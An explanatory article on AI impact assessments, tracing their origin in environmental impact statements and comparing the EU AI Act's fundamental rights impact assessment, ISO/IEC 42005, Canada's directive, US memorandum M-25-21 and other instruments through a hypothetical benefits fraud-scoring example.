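# AI impact assessments: how they are structured and how they relate to trustworthiness evaluation

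## What an AI impact assessment is

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system may affect people, groups and society, and what the responsible organisation will do about those effects. Organisations usually carry one out before deploying a system and revise it afterwards. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), a guidance standard from two of the main international standards bodies, covers benefits as well as harms.

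AI impact assessments have different names in different places. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". Canada's federal government uses the term "algorithmic impact assessment". Its rules, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, apply to any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, which can include a non-AI program that follows hand-written rules.

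Suppose a public agency pays benefits to people who are ill or out of work. It buys a model that scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud. Officers check the claims with the highest scores, and the agency suspends payment during the check. Even if the flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent far more often than claims picked at random, some honest claimants will still go weeks without money for rent. An impact assessment covers who those claimants are likely to be, how badly a suspension would hurt them, whether some groups would bear more of the harm than others, and what the agency could change. It also covers the gains, such as the money saved and the honest claimants who avoid a check because checks are better targeted.

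Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment even when an officer, rather than the model, makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover systems that inform the officer's decision by estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction or generating a score about a client.

### Where the idea comes from

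Impact assessment began with the environment. In 1969, as the US Congress debated a national environmental policy, Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University, urged senators to add an "action-forcing" mechanism to the bill. As a result, the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before taking any major action with significant environmental effects. The statement covers the expected effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency must consult other affected agencies and publish the statement. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* records that the document later became known as an "environmental impact statement".

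The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the Act imposes no duty to favour the environment, so an agency may describe the damage in full and go ahead. The Act has force because opponents can sue over a missing or inadequate statement. ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, reports that agencies frequently lose these suits. Courts then halt the project until the agency has completed the procedure. A procedural duty like this can be effective, but only if someone outside the agency can enforce it.

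*National Environmental Policy Act*, a Clinton White House chapter on the law's first decades, reports that over 25 US states and nearly 90 countries had followed the law's model. Later laws applied impact assessments to privacy. A US law of 2002 required federal agencies to carry out privacy impact assessments, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) wherever the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Meanwhile, companies were assessing the human rights effects of mines and other projects, a practice encouraged by United Nations principles of 2011. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the EU's newest assessment to both privacy and human rights assessments.

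The idea of impact assessments for algorithms is slightly older than the date usually given for it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* credits the AI Now Institute with introducing the concept in 2018. But the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), points to a "social impact statement" for algorithms that a group of researchers published in 2016. Developers were to answer its questions three times: at the design stage, before launch and after launch. Selbst had also made his own proposal, for predictive policing.

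AI Now's contribution was a full procedure for public agencies. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed five elements:

- The agency assesses its existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias.
- Outside researchers get access, so that they can track effects over time.
- The agency tells the public which systems it has or wants, before it acquires them.
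- The public can comment.
- People can challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

The last four elements distinguish the assessment from a DPIA, which, as Reisman and colleagues point out, involves no publication, no review by outside researchers and no route for individuals to object. They support their argument for early publicity with an example from New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir had given the city's police a predictive policing system free of charge. Because the police bought nothing, the arrangement was less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

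Canada turned the idea into a rule. Its directive dates from 4 March 2019, and new federal systems had to comply from 1 April 2020. Drafting was already under way in October 2017, half a year before the AI Now report, according to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so the directive did not simply put AI Now's proposal into force. The format is also quite different. Canada chose a scored questionnaire that departments complete and then publish, whereas AI Now followed the environmental impact statement, which can run to hundreds of pages of open-ended explanation.

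### Two purposes

According to Selbst, impact assessments are meant to make a system's builders think through its effects while they can still change it, and to record what the builders decided and why.

An impact assessment can change a system's design more easily if it is done early. Before the benefits agency signs a contract, it can ask for a model that ignores a claimant's address, or decide that payments will continue until an officer has read the file. A year later, it has trained its officers, rebuilt its payment software and promised savings to the finance ministry, so every change costs more and has more opponents. Selbst compares this to what programmers call technical debt, where an easy choice made early takes far more work to undo later.

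The record matters because complex systems are hard to explain after the event. Suppose a journalist discovers, two years on, that the model flags lone parents unusually often. The cause might be the training data, the choice of what counts as fraud, the threshold for a check, or a mix of these, and nobody may be able to tell which without notes on the choices made and the alternatives. Such notes also let an ombudsman see whether the agency knew of the problem and why it went ahead, and they can teach legislators something for the next system. Reisman and colleagues therefore want the record in two forms, one detailed enough for outside experts to scrutinise and one in plain language for everyone else.

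Selbst thinks the tool is most useful under particular conditions: a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, its makers have the expertise to estimate them but too little incentive to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. The benefits case fits well. The agency and its supplier can study thousands of scores and outcomes, while a claimant sees only that the money has stopped. (Selbst expects commercial incentives to weaken the design purpose more than the record-keeping one.)

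How much an assessment achieves also depends on the format of its questions. In the version of Canada's questionnaire that Selbst examined, the department chose from a menu of answers about who had collected the training data. Its answer showed where the data came from, but not why it chose that source, what else it considered, or what effects it expected. Selbst would ask the department to explain all of that in its own words, because a fixed list of questions can only identify problems that its writers already know about. He concludes that the closed format fails the record-keeping purpose entirely.

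That seems too harsh. The Canadian form has always had some written answers, which the government publishes, and in 2025 the government added more space for explaining effects and mitigations. A score also lets the government attach stricter duties to systems with more serious effects. Still, the objection to menus applies to the questions that use them.

### How it differs from other checks

Several other kinds of check sit close to an impact assessment, and organisations often run them on the same system. They answer different questions.

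| Check | What it asks | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| AI impact assessment | How may the system affect people, groups and society, and what will the organisation do about it? | What would a suspension do to honest claimants, and should payment continue during a check? |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Often the organisation considers risks to itself. | Could the agency face lawsuits, overspending or a scandal? |
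| Audit | Does a system or organisation meet set criteria? An outsider often does the work. | Do officers lift suspensions within the time that the agency's own rules allow? |
| Conformity assessment | Does the system meet the requirements of a particular law or standard? | Does the model meet the legal requirements for a high-risk system? |
| Technical testing | How does the model or system behave on chosen inputs, under stated conditions? | How many honest claims from last year does the model flag? |

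Impact assessment is hardest to distinguish from risk assessment. Mantelero finds no distinction between the two concepts in the EU's digital legislation, and the Government of Canada officially describes its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* as a "mandatory risk assessment tool". It is therefore more useful to ask whose risks are being assessed than to rely on the label. Wrongly suspending benefits may be a trivial risk to an agency, since few claimants will sue, but a disaster for a family that loses its home. By this test, Canada's tool is an impact assessment, because it considers effects on the rights, health and economic interests of individuals and communities. The two kinds of assessment can also be linked, as in the ISO/IEC scheme, where an organisation determines the effects on individuals and society and then includes them in its overall risk assessment.

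"Audit" is an even looser term. Selbst notes that people use it for a best-practice checklist, for a test of how a system treats matched inputs, and for the close supervision that financial regulators practise. He doesn't draw a firm boundary, and would accept any audit that serves the purpose of an impact assessment. But he sees a danger in checks with fixed criteria, and illustrates it with a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin. They imagine an algorithm that selects elderly people for processing into food, and show that it can pass as fair, accountable and transparent because the criteria cover how the algorithm chooses people but not whether the project should exist.

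Conformity assessment has the same limit, since a system can meet every requirement of a standard and still be wrong for a particular office. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes properties that developers can measure in the model alone, such as its tendency to leak personal data, from effects on people and society that depend on how someone deploys the model. Test results are evidence for an impact assessment, but they leave many of those effects undetermined.

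### Providers, deployers and affected people

Every assessment involves three groups. The provider is the organisation that develops or commissions an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Affected people are those the system's use may help or harm, whether or not they use it themselves. In the benefits case, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The affected people are the claimants, their children and anyone else who depends on the payment. If the agency had built the model itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

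The distinction matters because no single party knows enough. The company knows what data it trained the model on and how the model performed in tests. It probably does not know how long a suspension lasts, or whether officers treat a high score as a suggestion or a final decision. The agency knows these things or can find out, and claimants know what it is like to lose the money. Reisman and colleagues insist for this reason that a "system" is more than its software. Evaluating a tool that scores defendants requires understanding how judges and police officers shape its inputs and interpret its outputs.

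Companies often claim trade secrecy over their models, which can prevent a deployer from getting the information it needs from the provider. Reisman and colleagues advise agencies to require vendors, before signing a contract, to waive secrecy over information about testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. Their proposal makes the public agency responsible for the assessment, while Selbst focuses mainly on the firms that create the systems. The ISO/IEC standard is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI.

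### The usual sequence of steps

Most procedures follow roughly the same order, but assessors return to earlier steps as the work proceeds. The Government of Canada tells departments to complete its questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to confirm that the answers fit the system they built. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), a small study with eight AI practitioners from one technology company and five compliance experts, participants expected to use the template as a guide during design as well as for compliance before launch.

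In Canada, IT departments often ran the early AI impact assessments. Officials there said that assessments improve when lawyers and specialists in the relevant field take part (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*).

1. Decide whether the system needs an assessment. An office spell-checker does not. Nor, under Canada's rules, does a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation plainly sets that age. A fraud score does, because it assists an officer's judgement.
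2. Describe the system: its purpose, its data, the model, and what the agency does with the output. The suspension of payment belongs in this description as much as the score does.
3. Find the people whom the system may affect, and work out how. The agency would start with claimants and their dependants, then consider people who might stop claiming for fear of a check.
4. Gather evidence. This could include the provider's test results, the agency's own figures on past suspensions, and claimants' accounts of what a suspension did to them.
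5. Rate how serious each effect is. A week's delay that the agency makes good is a lesser harm than an eviction, which a late payment cannot undo.
6. Choose mitigations, meaning measures that make a harm less likely, less severe or easier to put right. The agency might keep paying until an officer has reviewed the file, or set up a fast route for appeals.
7. Decide. Someone with authority weighs the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place, and then approves the system, attaches conditions or turns it down.
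8. Review the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system or its use changes. If the agency later applies its model to a benefit for a different group of claimants, the old findings may no longer hold, even if nobody has altered a line of code.

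## Laws and standards that require or guide an assessment

Whether the benefits agency has to carry out an assessment depends on where it is. In the EU, it will have a legal duty to assess new systems from December 2027. A government directive already requires Canadian federal departments to carry out assessments, and a White House memorandum requires US federal agencies to do so. Colorado passed a law requiring assessments but repealed the requirement before it took effect. Organisations anywhere can follow the ISO/IEC standard voluntarily.

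### Who must assess under the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive fields that includes hiring, education, policing, credit and public benefits. Article 27 covers only the Annex III systems, except those that help run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity.

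Most organisations that use high-risk systems still have no duty to carry out a FRIA. Those that do are:

- bodies governed by public law, such as the benefits agency
- private organisations that provide public services, such as a company that runs social housing
- any organisation that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a carmaker that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to, even though both systems are high-risk.

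The fraud model very probably falls within Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Because a high score stops payment, the agency would be unwise to rely on any argument from the provider that the score only picks out files for an officer to read. The Act exempts fraud detection from the Annex III entry on credit scoring, but not from the entry on public benefits.

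The duty also depends on the provider's judgement. Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the list, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. If the provider is right, its customers owe no FRIA. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption, so a fraud score should not. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights and eight other civil society groups, reports that providers who make this declaration must still register in a public EU database. Since an amendment of July 2026, however, the public entry need not include the provider's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. A claimants' group trying to learn why an office never carried out a FRIA will therefore find less information there than the original law required.

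### What a FRIA must contain

Article 27(1) lists six elements, lettered (a) to (f). Some guides miscount them: Agent Liability EU gives seven, along with a starting date that has since changed. For the benefits agency, the six would look like this:

- **(a) The process.** The deployer describes how it will use the system in its own work, in line with the intended purpose. The agency would trace the route from a claim to a score, a suspension and a check.
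- **(b) Period and frequency of use.** The model might score each claim once, or score every claimant again each month for as long as they receive benefits.
- **(c) The people affected.** The deployer identifies the categories of people and groups that its use of the system is likely to affect. Here that includes claimants and their children.
- **(d) The specific risks of harm to those people.** A family might miss a rent payment after a false alarm. The deployer must take into account the information that the provider has to supply with the system.
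- **(e) Human oversight.** The agency would describe which officers read the flagged files and whether they can lift a suspension themselves, following the provider's instructions for use.
- **(f) What happens if the risks materialise.** This covers internal governance and complaints, such as who restores a payment, how quickly, and where a claimant can object.

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so element (d) calls for some estimate of both, though the article provides no scale for either. Element (f) concerns what the deployer does after a harm has occurred. No element expressly requires the agency to consider the most useful change it could make, which is to prevent the harm by continuing to pay until an officer has read the file. The list also omits the system's benefits and the alternatives to it, whereas US environmental impact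 statements must cover alternatives. The article also does not require a deployer to talk to anyone affected.

Because element (a) is tied to the intended purpose, a deployer that changes the purpose can take on far heavier duties. Suppose the agency had bought a general tool for sorting documents and turned it into a fraud scorer. If that made the tool high-risk, the agency would become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's obligations. The original supplier would have to help the agency with documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text of these provisions.

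In similar cases, a deployer may rely on a FRIA that it or someone else has already done, or on an impact assessment by the provider. For example, ten regional offices that use the same model under the same rules could reasonably share most of the work. They could share less if one office suspends payment at once and another waits for an officer's decision. The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed.

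After finishing the FRIA, the deployer sends the results on a completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer may be exempt from this step if the authority has allowed the system to be used before its conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The deployer does not need the authority to approve the FRIA before using the system.

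### The new dates and the draft template

Deployers originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. In its preamble, the regulation, also known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), attributes the change to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

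These reasons apply more to providers' duties than to the FRIA, because the agency needs no technical standard to work out how a month without money would affect a family. But the agency needs the provider's information for elements (d) and (e), and it may get little until the provider's duties apply. It therefore makes some sense to move the two dates together.

The wait could be much longer for public bodies. EDRi points out that systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 may avoid the full high-risk duties unless they are substantially modified, and that public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. If so, an agency that starts using its fraud model in mid-2027 could run it for three years before it has to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The civil society groups also expect some providers to rush their systems onto the market before the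 December 2027 deadline. Agencies can still do the assessment early, but those most likely to do so are probably the ones that least need a rule requiring it.

The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees it, to supply a questionnaire template. So far there is only a draft, published on 16 November 2026 and open for public comment until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office wrote it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and a draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The AI Office also invited deployers to express interest by 4 December in trying the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to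 use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

Because the article is so brief, the template's questions will largely determine how much detail an authority receives. The requirement to cover "the specific risks of harm" could produce a single line about possible errors, or several pages on what happens to different kinds of household when their payments stop.

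In the meantime, several unofficial guides are available. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire designed for public authorities. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises EU-funded researchers on how to combine a FRIA with an ethics assessment. The Commission published that advice with a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

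### When there is already a data protection assessment

The benefits agency will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as well, because the model uses personal data to assess individuals, who can lose their income as a result. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a DPIA describes the data processing and its purposes, assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people's rights and freedoms, and sets out measures to address those risks. Much of this overlaps with a FRIA.

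The original Article 27(4) of the EU AI Act addressed the overlap between the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only by stating that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. Under the 2026 amendment, a deployer whose DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27 may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA in its FRIA or include the relevant parts. The AI Office's template must allow for both options.

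There is a good case for combining the DPIA and the FRIA. Both need a description of the same claims process, and both draw on the same information from the provider, which Article 26(9) of the Act requires deployers to use for their DPIAs. If different teams write the two descriptions separately, the descriptions may contradict each other. Writing the same material twice also takes time that could be spent finding out how suspensions affect people. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, shows how a combined document can work. It begins with a single description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, then considers separately whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.

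The civil society groups accept cross-references where the DPIA covers the point, but they worry that deployers will declare that it covers everything and skip the FRIA or do only part of it. EDRi says that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but that the vast majority of organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms also come from the automation itself, the design of the system, or data that is not personal. The groups want a FRIA to cover access to services, power imbalances and people's ability to challenge an outcome.

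In the benefits case, a narrow DPIA might establish that the agency stores claims securely, deletes them on time and does not need claimants' addresses. Those findings are useful, but the DPIA would miss the effects on children who depend on the payment, whose own data the model may never use, and on people who are entitled to benefits but stop claiming because they fear a check.

The amended wording does not permit the shortcut, since it allows a cross-reference only where the DPIA already meets the obligation. Whether deployers take it anyway will depend on enforcement, where the article is weak. Deployers must send the authority their completed template, but Article 27 does not require them to attach the DPIA. An official who receives a form full of references to the DPIA cannot judge the answers without asking for it. Deployers could avoid this problem with little extra work by copying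 the relevant passages into the FRIA, and the final template could encourage them to do so.

A report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) took a similar position before the amendment existed. It drew partly on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. The agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler regulation as long as it does not weaken fundamental rights, and argued that assessing risks to rights also gives businesses legal certainty.

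### The ISO/IEC standard

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is a guidance standard. It is much more detailed than Article 27 but has no legal force of its own. A benefits agency could adopt all of it, use only the template at the back, or ignore it, but a contract or another law could require a particular organisation to follow it.

The core of the standard is in two clauses. Clause 5 covers the process an organisation sets up to do assessments repeatedly. This includes the timing and scope of assessments, who is responsible for them, how to analyse and report the results, who approves them, and how to monitor the system afterwards. The clause also advises organisations to set thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses. An agency might decide in advance that any system able to stop a payment needs a full assessment and a senior official's approval. Such a rule is more useful if the agency sets it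 before considering a particular supplier and savings target.

Clause 6 concerns the document that each assessment produces. It has headings for:

- the system's functions, purpose, intended uses and unintended uses
- the data and its quality
- the algorithms and models, and how the organisation developed them
- the place of use, including its geography and languages
- the people directly affected and other interested parties
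- benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
- measures to address the harms and benefits.

Several of these go beyond the EU list. The heading on languages, for example, would prompt the agency to check whether the model flags people more often when they fill in forms in their second language. Unintended uses matter too, because another department may later want the scores for a purpose the agency never assessed. But an EU deployer could not just submit a document arranged by clause 6, because the clause has no separate heading for human oversight or for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, both of which Article 27 requires.

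Five annexes support the two clauses. Annex A explains how to use the standard with ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard that sets requirements for an organisation's overall management of AI. Annex B does the same for ISO/IEC 23894, which covers managing AI risks. Annex C classifies harms and benefits, Annex D covers aligning the assessment with others the organisation has to do, and Annex E gives an example template. Annex D is relevant to the FRIA and DPIA problem because an organisation that plans its assessments together can decide early which document will hold each piece of analysis.

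### Canada's directive

The EU's duty depends on a list of fields. Canada's depends on the kind of decision that a system helps to make. Under the Government of Canada's guide to the directive, a system needs an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) if it meets five conditions:

1. A federal department uses it.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
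3. It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
5. It is in production, so its output has effects on real clients.

The third condition is broad, since the guide lists launching an investigation into a person's conduct as an example of an administrative decision. Choosing which claims to check may therefore count as a decision in its own right, even before the agency suspends a payment. The fifth condition also covers pilots whose results contribute to decisions about real people, so a department cannot avoid the assessment by calling a live system an experiment. Trials on sample data are exempt.

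The second condition requires more judgement. A department needs a new AIA if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, extends it to a different population of clients or uses it for another service. It does not need one for a security patch, or for retraining that leaves the system's capabilities and functioning much the same. The exemption for retraining could cover important changes. For example, a fraud model retrained on last year's cases might do the same job with the same overall accuracy but flag a different set of people. Departments would have to detect such a change through the monitoring that the directive separately requires.

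The first condition covers about 97 federal institutions but excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which administers child benefits as well as taxes, because of the agency's founding law. It also excludes provincial governments, which run most social assistance. National security systems are exempt, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a central review board for an exception, once the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved the request.

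Canada's scheme improves on the EU's most clearly in its timing. Departments complete one assessment at the start of design, which tells them which safeguards and consultations to plan for, and another before production, which they publish. Article 27 doesn't require an early round, so a FRIA finished the week before launch would satisfy it, even though Selbst's argument about the cost of late changes would by then apply in full.

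The questionnaire currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover the project and the reasons for automating, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact, and the data. The impact questions include how a decision affects rights, dignity, health and the environment, how long the effects last, and whether the department can reverse them. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The answers produce a score that sets the system's impact level, which determines the department's further duties. The Government of Canada advises departments to complete the questionnaire with a team from several disciplines and requires them to consult their lawyers from the concept stage.

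According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the department head, is responsible for the AIA. Amendments to the directive in June 2025 strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's timeline of AI policy.

### US federal agencies

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and operate, requires agencies to complete an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt. OMB set out this requirement in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-10, that also required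 impact assessments.

The word "principal" makes the US rule narrower than Canada's, which also covers scores that only inform an officer's decision. A US agency might argue that its fraud score only prompts a check, and that the officer's findings are the real basis for any decision. That argument would fail if the agency suspended payments before an officer had found anything, but it would be stronger if payments continued during the check. The definition therefore gives agencies a modest incentive to keep people in charge of harmful steps, such as suspending payments.

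The assessment has to cover:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefits
- the quality of the data and whether the model is suitable
- potential effects on the public, including on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- the schedule and procedure for reassessment
- costs
- the results of a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

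The last two items have no counterpart among the six elements of Article 27. A reviewer who did not help build a fraud model is more likely than its developers to question whether it works, although an internal reviewer is not fully independent because both reviewer and developer answer to the same agency head. The signature also gives journalists and inspectors the name of a person to ask about.

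Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, until 3 April 2026. Since that date, an agency has had to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them. Outsiders can compare those summaries with agencies' annual public inventories of AI uses, but the main check on compliance comes from within the executive branch.

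### Colorado's repeal

Colorado went further than the federal government by placing the duty on private companies. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI that makes or substantially influences important decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. Except for some small firms, deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system.

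The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, benefits and data, any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, performance metrics, and transparency and monitoring arrangements. Its focus on discrimination made it narrower than a FRIA. A fraud model that wrongly cut off people of every background at the same rate might have raised little concern under the Colorado test, even if many families lost their rent money.

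No deployer ever had to complete an annual assessment under the law, because the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then repealed it in May 2026 through Senate Bill 26-189. The new law replaces the assessments with duties to notify people about automated decisions, explain the outcome and provide human review.

These duties help individuals directly. A claimant who learns why their payments stopped, and can appeal to someone with the power to restore them, may benefit more from that than from a document in the agency's files. But the duties apply one case at a time, mostly after the harm has begun, and depend on people having the energy to complain. An annual assessment could have shown that a system was flagging lone parents twice as often as other claimants, which a lone parent could not discover from a letter about their own case. Colorado has kept the notice, reasons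 and appeals from its 2024 law but dropped the assessment.

### South Korea, California and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer products or services based on high-impact AI to "endeavour" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand, which is weaker than requiring the assessment itself. The Act also creates a commercial incentive, because public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed. A company that supplies fraud-detection models to government would therefore have a reason to do an assessment even if nobody could punish it for refusing.

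Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, in effect since 1 January 2026, require businesses to carry out a risk assessment before they process personal information in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy. This includes using automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or health care. A business must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers' privacy, and review the assessment at least every three years. It has until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and continue. The rules cover only businesses, so they do not apply to a public benefits agency.

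The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted this method, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. HUDERIA is guidance that accompanies the Council's Framework Convention on AI. This treaty obliges its parties to manage AI's risks in the same three areas, but they can choose another method.

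HUDERIA has four parts. First, in a context-based risk analysis, the assessor gathers information about the system, its design and the setting where it will be used, and decides whether a fuller assessment is necessary. A stakeholder engagement process then brings in people the system may affect. In the risk and impact assessment, the assessor examines how serious and likely the possible harms are, including how many people they would reach and whether they are reversible. A mitigation plan sets out how to avoid or reduce the harms and how victims can obtain a remedy. The assessor repeats the work as the system or its setting changes.

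For the benefits agency, the biggest difference from Article 27 would be HUDERIA's second part, in which the agency would talk to claimants before settling its list of harms. It might learn that a suspension also cuts people off from other help that requires proof of benefits. HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, so the agency would consider whether secret scoring makes its decisions harder for courts to review, a harm that is not specific to any one claimant.

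### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must act, and for which systems | When | What the document contains | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems; Annex III systems except critical infrastructure | Before first use; update when an element changes | Process, period and frequency of use, people affected, risks of harm, human oversight, response to harm | Applies from 2 December 2027, with later dates for some existing systems; template in draft |
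| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to use it; any AI system | The organisation sets the timing | System, data, models, place of use, people affected, benefits and harms, measures | Published May 2025; voluntary guidance |
| Canada's directive | Most federal departments; systems that make or support administrative decisions | Start of design, again before production, then regular review | Questionnaire on the project, system, algorithm, decision, impact, data and mitigation | In force; last amended June 2025 |
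| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies; high-impact AI | Before use, then periodic reassessment | Purpose and benefits, data and model, effects on the public, reassessment, costs, internal review, acceptance of risk | In force; agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Deployers, with exemptions for some small firms; AI behind important decisions | Every year and after substantial changes | Purpose, benefits, data, discrimination risks, performance, transparency, monitoring | Repealed May 2026 before it applied |
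| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI products or services | Before they offer them | Effects on fundamental rights | In force since January 2026; a duty to endeavour |
| California's privacy regulations | Businesses; processing with significant privacy risks, including some automated decisions | Before processing; review at least every three years | Purpose, data, benefits, privacy risks, safeguards | In force since January 2026; existing activities have until the end of 2027 |
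| HUDERIA | Governments and organisations that choose to use it | Throughout the system's life | Context, engagement with affected people, risks and impacts, mitigation plan | Adopted November 2024; voluntary guidance |

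## The documents an assessment draws on

Before the benefits agency can judge how its fraud model might affect people, it has to describe the model and how officers use it. Clauses 6.3 to 6.6 of the ISO/IEC standard set out what to describe. The agency can write some of this from its own records, but most of the technical detail has to come from the provider, often in documents it wrote for someone else.

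| What the assessor must know | Where it usually comes from | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and purpose (6.3) | Instructions for use, model card or system card | The model scores claims for likelihood of fraud, so that officers know which to check |
| Intended and unintended uses (6.3) | Instructions for use; a model card's list of out-of-scope uses | The provider may have meant the score to rank files, not to stop payments |
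| Data and its quality (6.4) | Datasheet, technical documentation | Past claims, and how investigators decided which were fraudulent |
| Algorithm and model, and how the developer built them (6.5) | Model card, technical documentation | What the model learned to predict, and how well it did in tests |
| Place, languages and conditions of use (6.6) | The deployer's own procedures, figures and staff | How long a suspension lasts, and which languages claimants speak |

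The standard treats information about the data separately from documentation of its quality, with good reason. A provider might describe its data as five years of claims with a fraud label on each, even if investigators checked only a tenth of them. A "no fraud found" label would then often mean that the claim was never checked, and a model trained on such labels would partly learn to predict whom investigators suspected.

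### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers publish several kinds of document voluntarily. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its possible biases. A model card describes a model's uses, performance, biases and limitations. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025, *Impact Assessment Card*). A system card covers a model together with the safeguards and software around it, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major model.

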